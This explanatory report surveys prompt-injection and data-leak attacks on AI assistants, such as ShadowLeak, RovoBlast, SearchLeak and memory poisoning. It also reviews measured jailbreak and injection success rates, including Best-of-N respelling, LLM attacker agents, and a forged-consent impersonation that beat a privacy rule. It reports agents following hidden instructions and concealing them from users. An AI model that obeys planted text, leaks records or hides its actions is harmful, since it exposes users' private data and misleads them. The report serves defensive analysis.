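Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT, called ShadowLeak, that let an email with nearly invisible instructions extract data from a user's Gmail inbox. OpenAI patched it in early August 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Earlier attacks of this kind had made ChatGPT attach stolen data to a web address, so OpenAI stopped it from altering the addresses it was given. In September Radware reported ZombieAgent, an attack that could send data out without altering any address. Bugcrowd, the company that handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within days.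 OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, but Radware doesn't describe the fix.

PromptArmor blames the flaw in Atlassian's Rovo on the lack of any check on whether Rovo composed a web address itself. If Atlassian added such a check, it would block the attack PromptArmor demonstrated, but it would resemble the restriction that ZombieAgent got around.

PromptArmor also found that turning off Rovo's web search still left administrators exposed, because the setting didn't remove the tool that opened web pages. The Hacker News notes that Atlassian describes the setting without specifying whether it covers web addresses that Rovo composes. Administrators can instead block Rovo for particular products or limit which groups can use it, but its chat remains available on a site as long as Rovo is on for any Jira product there.

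Willison argues that removing one of the three capabilities is the only reliable way to prevent these leaks, and he concentrates on exits because they are generally the easiest to remove. Varonis, which found the Rovo link flaw, warns in *RovoBlast* (2026) that blocking one exit doesn't end the risk, because attackers look for another trusted route. The two positions are compatible, since Willison's advice works only if every exit is removed. Varonis also mentions SearchLeak, another of its findings, in which the assistant had no internet access of its own but data still left through trusted services and the user's browser.

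Broader fixes reduce an assistant's usefulness more. Rehberger reports that Amazon dealt with a leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links, which removes that route however an attacker writes the address. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft reportedly responded to EchoLeak by adding options to keep outside messages out of Copilot in some situations. Ignoring outside email prevents attacks through it, but also stops the assistant from summarising a customer's emailed complaint.

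A test of Manus, an agent that people can connect to Gmail, suggests why blocking the routes by which data can leave doesn't stop an agent from following hidden instructions. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs sent an email containing such an instruction. Manus warned its user about the email, but the researchers concluded that it had begun to carry out the instruction before a separate safeguard interrupted it. When they disguised an instruction in an unusual code, Manus ran it on its server and gave the warning afterwards. The instruction was harmless, and the researchers say the company has since fixed the flaw.

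### Links that supply the user's message

Unlike the other cases, RovoBlast delivered the attacker's instructions through a link. A web address can include text for a site to fill in, and Rovo's site placed that text in the chat and ran it. If a signed-in employee clicked the link, Rovo received the attacker's message as though the employee had typed it.

This attack falls between direct and indirect injection because the attacker writes the text, but it arrives as the user's own message. A defence that only marked retrieved documents as untrusted would miss it. In the demonstration, one click sent out a private API key stored in Confluence. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers on 8 July 2026, and the researcher who reported it confirmed the fix.

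Varonis had found the same weakness in the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot in January 2026 and named that attack Reprompt. SearchLeak, disclosed in June, affected the search feature in the business version. It began with a link to a genuine microsoft.com address, so anti-phishing tools were unlikely to flag it, according to The Next Web. One click could expose email, calendar entries and indexed files. Dolev Taler of Varonis explains in *SearchLeak* (2026) that the attack chained several weaknesses, which Microsoft has fixed. In August, TechRadar reported another Varonis attack, CoSnitch, in *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. CoSnitch combined a malicious link with false entries in Copilot's memory, and Microsoft has patched it too.

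Software can guard against prompts delivered through a link more easily than it can make a model ignore text in a document. It could show the employee the text from the link and wait for her to send it. Varonis complained that Rovo gave no warning and asked for no confirmation. A careless employee might still press send, but she would have a chance to notice that she hadn't written the message.

### Harm without a leak

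Planted text can do damage inside the company even when every route for sending data out is blocked. Radware showed that a shared file could make ChatGPT save an attacker's rules in its memory. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, including in new chats. ChatGPT wrote the false memory itself in this attack, whereas Leong had placed forged notices directly in agents' memory.

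Radware used the planted rules mainly to steal data, but it also changed a user's saved medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. That attack didn't need to send any data out. At the clinic, an outsider's booking form might get the staff assistant to delete a patient's allergy from the record or falsely tell the receptionist that an appointment had been cancelled. Willison's three conditions are for data theft, so a clinic that removed one of them would still need to restrict what the assistant could change.

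A hidden instruction can also lead an employee to carry out the harmful step. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* covers research that the security firm Barracuda published on 7 October 2026. One invoice email contained a hidden instruction for the assistant summarising the inbox, telling it to add an urgent task to change a supplier's bank details. An employee who trusted the summary might then pay the attacker.

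### Evidence of real attacks

Barracuda's examples are evidence that attackers now put hidden instructions in real emails. One campaign combined an ordinary phishing message for the human reader with instructions meant to make an AI assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was or show that any assistant followed the instructions. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking AI agents this way.

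There is much less evidence that anyone has stolen company records by indirect injection. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used EchoLeak to do so, and neither Rovo report mentions a real victim. This is only mildly reassuring, because such thefts can be hard to detect. Aim's email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, and PromptArmor found that a user who reopened the chat saw the suggested ticket changes but no trace of the theft. Varonis adds that an assistant's activity under an employee's identity looks much like the employee's normal work.

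The clinic's database log would have the same limitation. It would show only that a receptionist's account had read the notes of Monday's patients on Monday morning. To find the theft, someone would also have to check the email tool's log and notice that the notes had gone to a stranger.

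## How often guardrails fail in tests

Published rates of guardrail failure range from 0.01% to 94%, but both the models and the tests differ a good deal. Some tests count harmful text, while others count disclosed secrets, breaches of a company's data policy or forbidden tool calls. The latter are more relevant to a clinic choosing a model if it fears that a stranger will read a patient's notes.

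### Harmful text

In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 hostile prompts, one at a time. In the multi-turn test, the attacker adapted to the model's replies, for example by taking on a role, rewording a refused request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. This test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations.

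Single-turn attacks succeeded 2.2% to 64.9% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks succeeded 7.9% to 88.3% of the time. The models also ranked differently on the two tests, as the results for these seven show.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
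| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 resisted single-turn attacks nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.5, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Claude. Nova 2 Lite failed about a third of the single-turn tests, yet it had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models. Turning on reasoning halved the multi-turn rate for Grok 4.1 Fast, so a company's choice of settings can matter as much as its choice of model.

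The extra turns probably don't explain all of the difference, since Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in the multi-turn test, where the attacker had more chances. The two tests also seem to have used different requests. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice stood out in one, and murder and the exploitation of people in the other. The multi-turn rate is measured per attack, and conversations averaged nearly five attacks, so the share of conversations with at least one success may be higher.

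Conley and Chang chose some of the prompts because they were known to work well, and they warn that the rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in the real world. They also took the success labels from Cisco's earlier testing without rechecking them. Cisco has a commercial interest in the results. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) says they are meant to inform Cisco's AI Defense product. Cisco's report concludes that security has to move outside the model, which suits that interest, but David C, writing for a government agency, reached a similar conclusion.

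These results have little bearing on database leaks because the tests did not reproduce a finished product with its own system prompt and filters, and most requests were for harmful text. The most relevant category was prompt extraction, in which the attacker tries to get the model to reveal its instructions. It succeeded in 41% of 75 attacks, but each model faced only five.

The tested models are also no longer the newest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists multi-turn jailbreaks better than earlier OpenAI models, including jailbreaks by attackers that OpenAI had not used in training.

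### Planted secrets

A secret-keeping game tests disclosure more directly. The organisers give a chatbot a secret to protect and invite people to extract it. If players have to submit the exact secret, nobody needs to judge the conversation, and a secret the model invented doesn't count.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box. The contest had 217 active players and 11 challenges, some about extracting data and others about manipulating the chatbot's output. Players solved about 75% of the data-extraction tasks and 83% of the manipulation tasks. About 98% of players completed the introductory challenge, but only 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence.

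These rates are per player rather than per message, so a player who succeeded after a hundred failures counted the same as one who succeeded at once. The results suggest that most motivated people can get past a simple guardrail and that layered guardrails stop many of them, at least for ten days. The results don't show how a chatbot connected to a database would have performed, because in games like this the secret is usually already in the model's context, whereas the clinic's software could avoid fetching a neighbour's record at all.

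*Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) used a more realistic secret and replaced the human players with a model. In one scenario, an agent answered an insurer's questions about a claim on behalf of a hospital. Its system prompt contained an invented patient's records, with every item labelled as appropriate or inappropriate to disclose. The attacking model played the insurer and had up to 100 turns to learn the patient's family medical history, which the agent was supposed to withhold.

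The version of the attacker that planned several steps ahead obtained the family history of 65% of the patients, and the version that chose a new tactic at each turn obtained it for 75%. Two existing attacks, which Das and colleagues ran for comparison, succeeded for 15% and 55%. In a second scenario, an agent arranged job interviews while keeping the rest of a candidate's calendar private. The new attackers obtained information about confidential meetings in 35 to 45% of cases and about other job interviews in 55%, while the two existing attacks revealed neither.

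When nobody attacked the agents, they usually finished their tasks within two to five turns and leaked nothing, so the leaks came from the attacks. These relied mainly on pointed questions and less on claims of authority. Most successful attacks took 20 turns or fewer.

The attacker could also infer a secret that the agent never stated. In one conversation, the agent mentioned that a patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the attacker correctly concluded that she had depression. In this test, the attacker identified the mental health condition of 70% of patients. But it was wrong about every patient who had no such condition, because it mistook general talk about depression or anxiety for a hint. A clinic would still have to worry about the correct inferences, though the attacker might not know which ones were correct.

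Each rate comes from only 20 patients or candidates, so one person changes it by five percentage points. The agents all ran on Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized model that is now old. Giving the attacker a larger model raised the attacker's success rate on family history from 65% to 90%, but that model also came from a different company, so size may not be the only reason.

The audit is good evidence about what can happen once a record is in the model's context. If the clinic's assistant needs a patient's notes to answer one question, a patient or insurer may get it to reveal more than the clinic intended. The audit isn't evidence that the assistant would fetch somebody else's record, since the tested agents had all the private data from the start.

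### A company's data policy

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had to fetch the data themselves. The Salesforce team filled two test organisations on the company's platform with tens of thousands of invented records and gave each agent tools to query them.

For each organisation, the test included 240 questions that an agent should refuse. A third were requests for other customers' private details, such as telephone numbers and orders. The rest were requests for internal business figures or confidential company knowledge, such as unpublished pricing rules. The questions were direct, with no jailbreak or false claim.

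Huang and colleagues tested the agents with a standard system prompt, then added an instruction to decline requests for sensitive information. The table gives single-turn results in the business-to-business organisation for five of the nine models. It also shows how well the agents did two ordinary customer-service tasks, because an instruction that makes an agent refuse more may also make it less useful.

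| Model | Refused, standard prompt | Refused, added rule | Tasks, standard prompt | Tasks, added rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% | 37.5% | 18.1% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |

The near-zero refusal rates under the standard prompt are less worrying than the rates with the added rule, because the standard prompt did not explicitly tell the agents to refuse such questions. With the rule, even the most cautious model refused only 62.9% of the questions, and its rate fell to 47.9% in longer conversations. Huang and colleagues conclude that protecting confidentiality lowers performance, but the effect varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost six points on the ordinary tasks, while GPT-4o mini lost none.

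This set-up resembles the clinic's more than a secret-keeping game does, because the agent decided whether to query a customer database. But Huang and colleagues measured how often agents refused, not how often they leaked data. GPT-4o judged whether the agent refused or showed some sign of knowing that the information was confidential. An agent that tried to answer and found nothing, or made up a telephone number, would have failed the test without exposing anyone. The agents often failed at ordinary tasks, so some of the questions they didn't refuse probably produced no real data. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and Fei and Yang found that newer ones follow written access rules more often.

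### Unauthorised tool calls

The largest set of attacks on agents with tools comes from a public competition in March and April 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, and Britain's AI Security Institute invited people to attack 22 models in 44 invented workplaces. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for a share of $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke every kind of policy at least once.

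In one successful attack, which used simulated tools and records, a user persuaded a medical assistant to make a forbidden tool call and disclose another patient's records. Patient 20417 has been trying to do almost exactly the same thing.

Participants could use direct or indirect injection. Direct attacks breached confidentiality in 7.8% of sessions and indirect attacks in 29.8%. Direct attacks caused forbidden actions in 4.2% of sessions and indirect attacks in 36.8%. A clinic that tested only what its patients might type would therefore miss the more successful kind of attack.

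Across all categories, 12.7% of sessions ended in a success, but only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million). The rates differ because a participant could make many attempts in one session, so news reports and sales material can choose the higher or lower figure to suit their purpose.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that covered only indirect attacks. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are per attempt, so they are not directly comparable with the 27.1% of sessions in which indirect attacks succeeded in 2025. The later competition was also stricter, since attackers had to manipulate the agent without the user noticing.

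The two competitions gave different results on whether an attack that beats one model will work on another. In the 2025 competition, attacks that beat the more resistant models usually worked on the weaker ones too. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that beat the open model Qwen but failed on every closed model. Both results could hold if attacks transfer more easily from strong models to weak ones than from weak to strong. If so, a clinic that collects known attacks on a free model would learn little about a stronger commercial one.

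The competitions are the most relevant of these tests to a leak through a connected chatbot, because the agent had tools and a policy and faced a hostile user or document. However, they measured only what the model attempted.

### What developers report

Developers now publish prompt injection figures in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI measures resistance with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. According to OpenAI, in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, while its predecessor resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), a secondary source, gives OpenAI's figures for another model in the same family.

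Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out in July. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes its results on a Gray Swan benchmark that allows up to 15 attempts. Gray Swan has since launched its own public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the tracker's results.

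The table converts OpenAI's resistance figures into attack success rates, so lower is better throughout.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own | Average per query | 0.21% indirect, 0.01% direct |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Average per query | 2.87% indirect, 0.01% direct |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Average per query | 3.77% indirect, 0.05% direct |
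| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Anthropic | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Anthropic | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Anthropic | Up to 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Anthropic | Up to 15 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | Up to 15 | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan tracker | Up to 15 | 64.7% |
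| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | Up to 15 | 94.3% |

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* is the source for GPT-5.6 Sol's results in OpenAI's test.

This table can't be used to rank all the models, because some scores, such as Astra's 0.21% and Opus 5's 0.2%, come from different attackers in different tests. Even the two sets of Gray Swan results may not match, since iAfrica reports that Gemini 4 Argon did best on the tracker, with Anthropic's models close behind, although Opus 5 had scored 2.0% in July. Large differences on the same tracker, such as that between Argon and Nemotron, are much more reliable.

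OpenAI's figures may also overstate how well its models resist attacks, because it uses GPT-Red to train them. A model trained against one attacker should resist it better than an unfamiliar one. Gray Swan's tracker avoids this problem to some extent. The company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia. Nvidia's Nemotron came last on prompt injection, so the partnership doesn't seem to have biased the results in Nvidia's favour.

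Failure rates also depend on where the model is working. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. For Opus 4.8, it reports that a single attempt succeeded 7.03% of the time in coding, or 2.09% with safeguards. The newer model isn't necessarily worse at resisting attacks while coding, since the attacks may have become stronger.

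Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. However, 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a failure rate of 1 or 2%, and the result isn't specific to customer databases. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is closer to that use because it tests office tasks in which an attacker tries to steal data. PromptArmor says that no other known benchmark has produced a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, which conflicts with the 2.5% attack success rate on Gray Swan's tracker.

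### What distorts the rates

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the 2026 competition, 2.2% in Cisco's single-turn test and 4.7% in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes as using "very strong" attacks. The rates could differ even if the model did not change, because the competition counted volunteers' weak attempts along with their good ones, and a benchmark of strong attacks leaves the weak ones out.

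Selecting attacks in advance can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI built one of its jailbreak tests from prompts that an attacking model had designed to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that those older models did badly on it for this reason, so part of a newer model's lead comes from the choice of prompts. A fixed set of prompts also becomes too easy once developers have trained against similar attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used tests, scoring too close to perfect for the tests to reveal remaining weaknesses.

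The 2025 competition awarded some prizes for the number of successful attacks, which rewarded participants for returning to easy targets. This probably raised the overall success rate, because more of the attempts were on easy scenarios. The organisers also added OpenAI's o3 late, after participants had had weeks to refine their attacks, and they warn that this may have inflated the success rate against it. Inexperienced participants lowered the success rate per attempt by sending messages that had no real chance of working.

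Automated judges sometimes miss real leaks and sometimes report false ones. Das and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators and found no false alarms, but it missed one leak among the 20 patients in each family-history test. Judges built on different models gave identical scores only 68% of the time. In the 2025 competition, an automated judge scored the attacks first and human experts reviewed appeals. Participants had reason to appeal only when the judge wrongly rejected an attack, so the appeals probably raised the number of recorded successes. The scoring rule can affect results more than the judge does, as Leong's three averages for the same trials showed.

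Most test chatbots have no real access control, which is the largest distortion in the results for a company with a database. Their tools are simulated, or the private data is already in the prompt, so the model's decision alone determines the outcome. Such tests greatly overstate the risk of a leak from a chatbot whose database checks each user's permissions. They are more accurate for the clinic's booking assistant, whose service account can read every record. They may understate the harm there, because an attack counts as one success whether it obtains one row or 40,000.

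### Live deployments

None of these studies measured how often chatbots in live use leak company records. Conley and Chang say that their rates don't estimate real-world prevalence, and TechRepublic gives the same warning about OpenAI's rates. Cross attributes to IBM an average cost of $5.89 million for a breach caused by prompt injection, but that figure, even if correct, doesn't measure how many breaches occur.

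Calculating how often guardrails fail in real use requires counting both the attacks on real chatbots and the leaks, which are both hard to detect. Published cases such as EchoLeak don't provide these counts because they are demonstrations.

The clinic therefore can't multiply a 2% success rate by its 40,000 patients and expect 800 leaks, because almost none of the patients will ever attack the assistant, and one who does may keep trying for weeks.

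## Automated attacks and repeated attempts

Patient 20417 could write a short program that sends requests to the booking assistant all night, changing the wording each time. Even a guardrail that rarely fails may fail before morning. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1%, this is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500.

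The formula requires the chance of success for one particular request, but published rates are usually averages over many requests. Suppose the clinic tests its assistant with ten forbidden requests. One of them, for a neighbour's appointment time, succeeds 10% of the time, and the other nine never do. The average is still 1%, but repetition has a very different effect than if every request had a 1% chance. The table gives the share of requests that succeed at least once.

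| Attempts at each request | Every request has a 1% chance | One request in ten has a 10% chance, the rest none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 10% |

A tester who tried each request once could not tell these two assistants apart.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, given earlier, may show a mild version of the same effect. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with up to 15. If every case had the same 0.2% chance, 15 independent attempts would have succeeded 3.0% of the time. The observed rate would be lower if a few cases were much easier than the rest, though the attempts may also not have been independent.

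### How success grows with attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known measurements. The researchers' program took a harmful request, scrambled some letters, changed capitals at random and altered a few characters. It sent the result to a model and tried again with new changes until it got a harmful answer or had failed 10,000 times. The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and checked the apparent successes by hand.

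GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 89% of the requests within 10,000 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. Claude had answered 0.6% when asked once in normal spelling, and it reached 41% within 100 attempts.

Some of this growth came from randomness in the model's replies, but changing the spelling mattered more. On the strongest model from each of three companies, the altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the same requests sent 500 times unchanged.

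Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted the results well. If *S* is the share of requests that have succeeded within *N* attempts, their formula is −ln *S* = *aN*^(−*b*), where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. Once *S* is close to 1, −ln *S* is nearly equal to the share of requests that have not succeeded, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts that share by about the same factor. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but it underestimated success on the models that turned out to be most vulnerable.

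These models are now old, but researchers are still working out why success grows this way. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the problem with averages. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. After many attempts, the share of requests that still hold out then falls in proportion to *N*^(−α). The constant α is small when many requests have a chance close to zero. With α at 0.3, for example, a tenfold increase in attempts halves the number of holdouts. (One sentence in the paper links a small α to fast growth, but the formula implies the opposite.)

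This spread also explains why a short test can understate the risk. A simple forecast puts each request's success rate over 100 attempts into the repeated-attempt formula, so it predicts that a request that failed every time will never succeed. But a request with a true success rate of 0.3% per attempt will fail 100 times in a row about three times in four, and has a 95% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. When Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to forecast the result of 1,000, the simple method's forecasts were off by 12 points on average and were never too high. Their own method was off by 1.7 points.

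One study tested GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B with three kinds of attack. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random spelling changes succeeded on 93% of the requests within 1,000 attempts, and a model trained to rewrite requests succeeded on nearly all of them. The third attack, which adds strings of text that a model has learned to generate, did better than the spelling changes on the first attempt, but they overtook it by the fifteenth, and it reached only 75% at 1,000 attempts. Single-attempt success rates therefore did not predict which of these two attacks would succeed more often over many attempts.

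The highest of these figures may be too high because software judged the replies. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 200, an attack that never worked would appear to succeed on 99% of requests within 1,000 attempts. The spelling attack's measured success rate on Llama was 98% with one judge and 88% with another.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law itself. In Biroli's model, each request has a fixed difficulty, and each rewording adds a random amount to it. As attempts increase, the number of requests that have resisted every attempt then falls faster than a power law predicts, so a power-law forecast would make the chatbot look safer than it is. This is consistent with the low forecasts that Hughes and colleagues got for the most vulnerable models. Biroli's model, with five constants fitted to at most 100 rewordings of each request, also predicted the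 results at 10,000.

The evidence comes from five small open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the tests, Biroli added random noise to the numbers that represent a request inside the model, which a customer typing into a chatbot can't do. Biroli also adjusted the amount of noise until attacks succeeded a few per cent of the time, so the experiment shows the shape of the growth but not any product's failure rate.

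More attempts help an attacker only if they differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this difference must come from the attacker's wording or from randomness in the chatbot and its defences. If the clinic's assistant always picked the most likely token and received the same message each time, the hundredth reply would match the first. The paper recommends reporting how many replies were distinct. In its main tests, the typical share of distinct replies was 97 to 100%.

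All of these studies measured harmful text. None tested a request for a neighbour's record, for which the chances of success may be spread differently.

### Attackers that read the replies

An attacker can also use a second language model to write messages to the target. This model reads each reply, scores how close the reply came to the goal, and uses the score to write the next message. Unlike random respelling, this method can make use of a refusal. For example, if the booking assistant replied that only staff may see the full list, the attacking model could claim to be staff.

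Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, used four reasoning models to attempt jailbreaks. Each attacker received one set of instructions and a harmful goal, then held a ten-message conversation with the target without further human help. The researchers ran every attacker against nine targets on 70 harmful requests, for a total of 2,520 conversations.

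The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got the most harmful grade of answer in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. The figure therefore reflects repeated attempts at each request. The rates for individual models are more useful. An attacker's rate counts success against any target, and a target's rate counts failure against any attacker.

| Role | Model | Share of the 70 requests |
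|---|---|---|
| Attacker | DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% |
| Attacker | Grok 3 Mini | 87.1% |
| Attacker | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
| Attacker | Qwen3 235B | 12.9% |
| Target | DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |
| Target | GPT-4o | 61.4% |
| Target | o4-mini | 34.3% |
| Target | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% |

The conversations made the attacks more effective. When the researchers put the requests directly to the targets, even the weakest target gave answers rated in the most harmful grade only about 4% of the time. The attackers used flattery or built rapport in 85% of their messages, and often presented the request as research or as hypothetical.

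Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is essential to the attack, because DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before it answers, did badly as an attacker. It got the most harmful grade in only 4 of 900 replies. Reasoning evidently isn't enough without some skill at deception, though, since Qwen3 235B does reason and its average harm score was even lower (0.55, against 0.89 for DeepSeek-V3 on a sample of the requests). Qwen often revealed its plans to the target, and sometimes lost track of whether it was the attacker or the target.

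According to the study, such attacks are inexpensive. An attacker needs one capable model and a page of instructions, whereas earlier methods required skilled people or specially trained software. Each conversation takes only ten messages, though the attacker also pays for the model's reasoning between them.

A more elaborate attacker can plan the whole conversation. *Before the Script, Set the Stage* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defined 18 elements of persuasion, such as urgency, authority and a clear task, and used software to search for the best combination at each of four turns. The software tested combinations in conversations, had a model score the replies from 1 to 5, and spent more of its remaining attempts on variations of the combinations that scored well. A separate module kept the invented situation consistent across messages.

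On 80 HarmBench requests, this search succeeded every time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B, 58.8% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 42.5% against GPT-OSS-120B. Making the request concrete and practical helped most, and some appeals to legitimacy made the attack less effective.

Chen and colleagues also report an average of 2.46 messages to the target per request, counting just the conversation the search finally selected. The search could run up to 24 trial conversations of up to four messages each, so a difficult request might take 96 messages in all. The clinic's logs would record the failed conversations too.

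### A search for ways to leak private data

Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, used the same kind of loop to extract private information. In each simulation, one agent was supposed to protect a person's private details, and a second agent tried to get them by email or another messaging tool. The people and applications were simulated, but a leak counted only if the first agent disclosed the details through a tool.

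The study's main measure, leak velocity, reflects how quickly the guarding agent discloses private details as well as whether it does. A detail scores 1 if the agent discloses it in its first action, 0.37 in its second, 0.21 in its third, and 0 if it never does. Leak velocity is the average of these scores, expressed as a percentage. Because later leaks score lower, the plain leak rate, meaning the share of conversations with any leak, was usually several points higher.

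When GPT-4.1 mini ran both agents with simple instructions, the average leak velocity across 100 scenarios was 31.2%. Upgrading the attacker to the larger GPT-4.1 raised the average only to 33.0%, while upgrading the guarding agent cut it to 16.5%. A stronger model therefore helped defence more than attack, at least until the attacker had better instructions.

Zhang and Yang chose five scenarios that had leaked very little. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro read the transcripts of earlier attempts and try to write better instructions for the attacker. Thirty searches ran in parallel for ten rounds, and whenever one found a new best attack, the others received its transcripts. Each scenario took about 400 simulated conversations. Zhang and Yang then ran a similar search for a better defence and repeated the cycle.

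1. The original attacker simply asked for the information. Leak velocity was 3.4%.
2. The first attack search found that the attacker should claim the person had already consented, and add a false emergency. Leak velocity rose to 76.0%.
3. The first defence search produced a rule that the guarding agent must get explicit consent from the person concerned. Leak velocity fell to 2.5%.
4. The second attack search found a way to satisfy that rule. The attacker wrote a message in which it pretended to be the person and gave consent, then asked for the information as itself. Leak velocity rose to 42.2%.
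5. The second defence search produced a fixed sequence of steps. The guarding agent had to check the sender's identity each time and contact the person directly if necessary. Leak velocity fell to 7.1%, and further searching didn't find a more effective attack.

The attacker sent the forged consent from their own email account. Zhang and Yang think such a crude trick would never fool a person. The guarding agent could see the sender's address but accepted the message's claim, much as GPT-3.5 had accepted a wrong user number from a user in the job-listings test.

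One search shows how quickly feedback can improve an attack. An employer wanted an employee to disclose his girlfriend's private troubles. The best attack in the first round appealed to his loyalty and had a leak velocity of 7%. By the eighth round, the attacker was claiming that an official review required the information, and the leak velocity was 96%. No one had suggested that the attacker claim authority. The leak velocity fell to 87% after two more rounds, so more searching didn't always help.

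The searches also exposed a weakness in defences that nobody had tested this way. A comprehensive set of privacy instructions, which a model wrote without any search, kept leak velocity to 1.4% against the simple attacker. Leak velocity rose to 46.3% after a search aimed at those instructions.

Zhang and Yang then put other models in the guarding role without repeating the search. The table shows leak velocity at each of the five stages.

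| Model guarding the data | Direct request | False consent | Consent rule added | Impersonation | Identity checks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (used in the search) | 3.4% | 76.0% | 2.5% | 42.2% | 7.1% |
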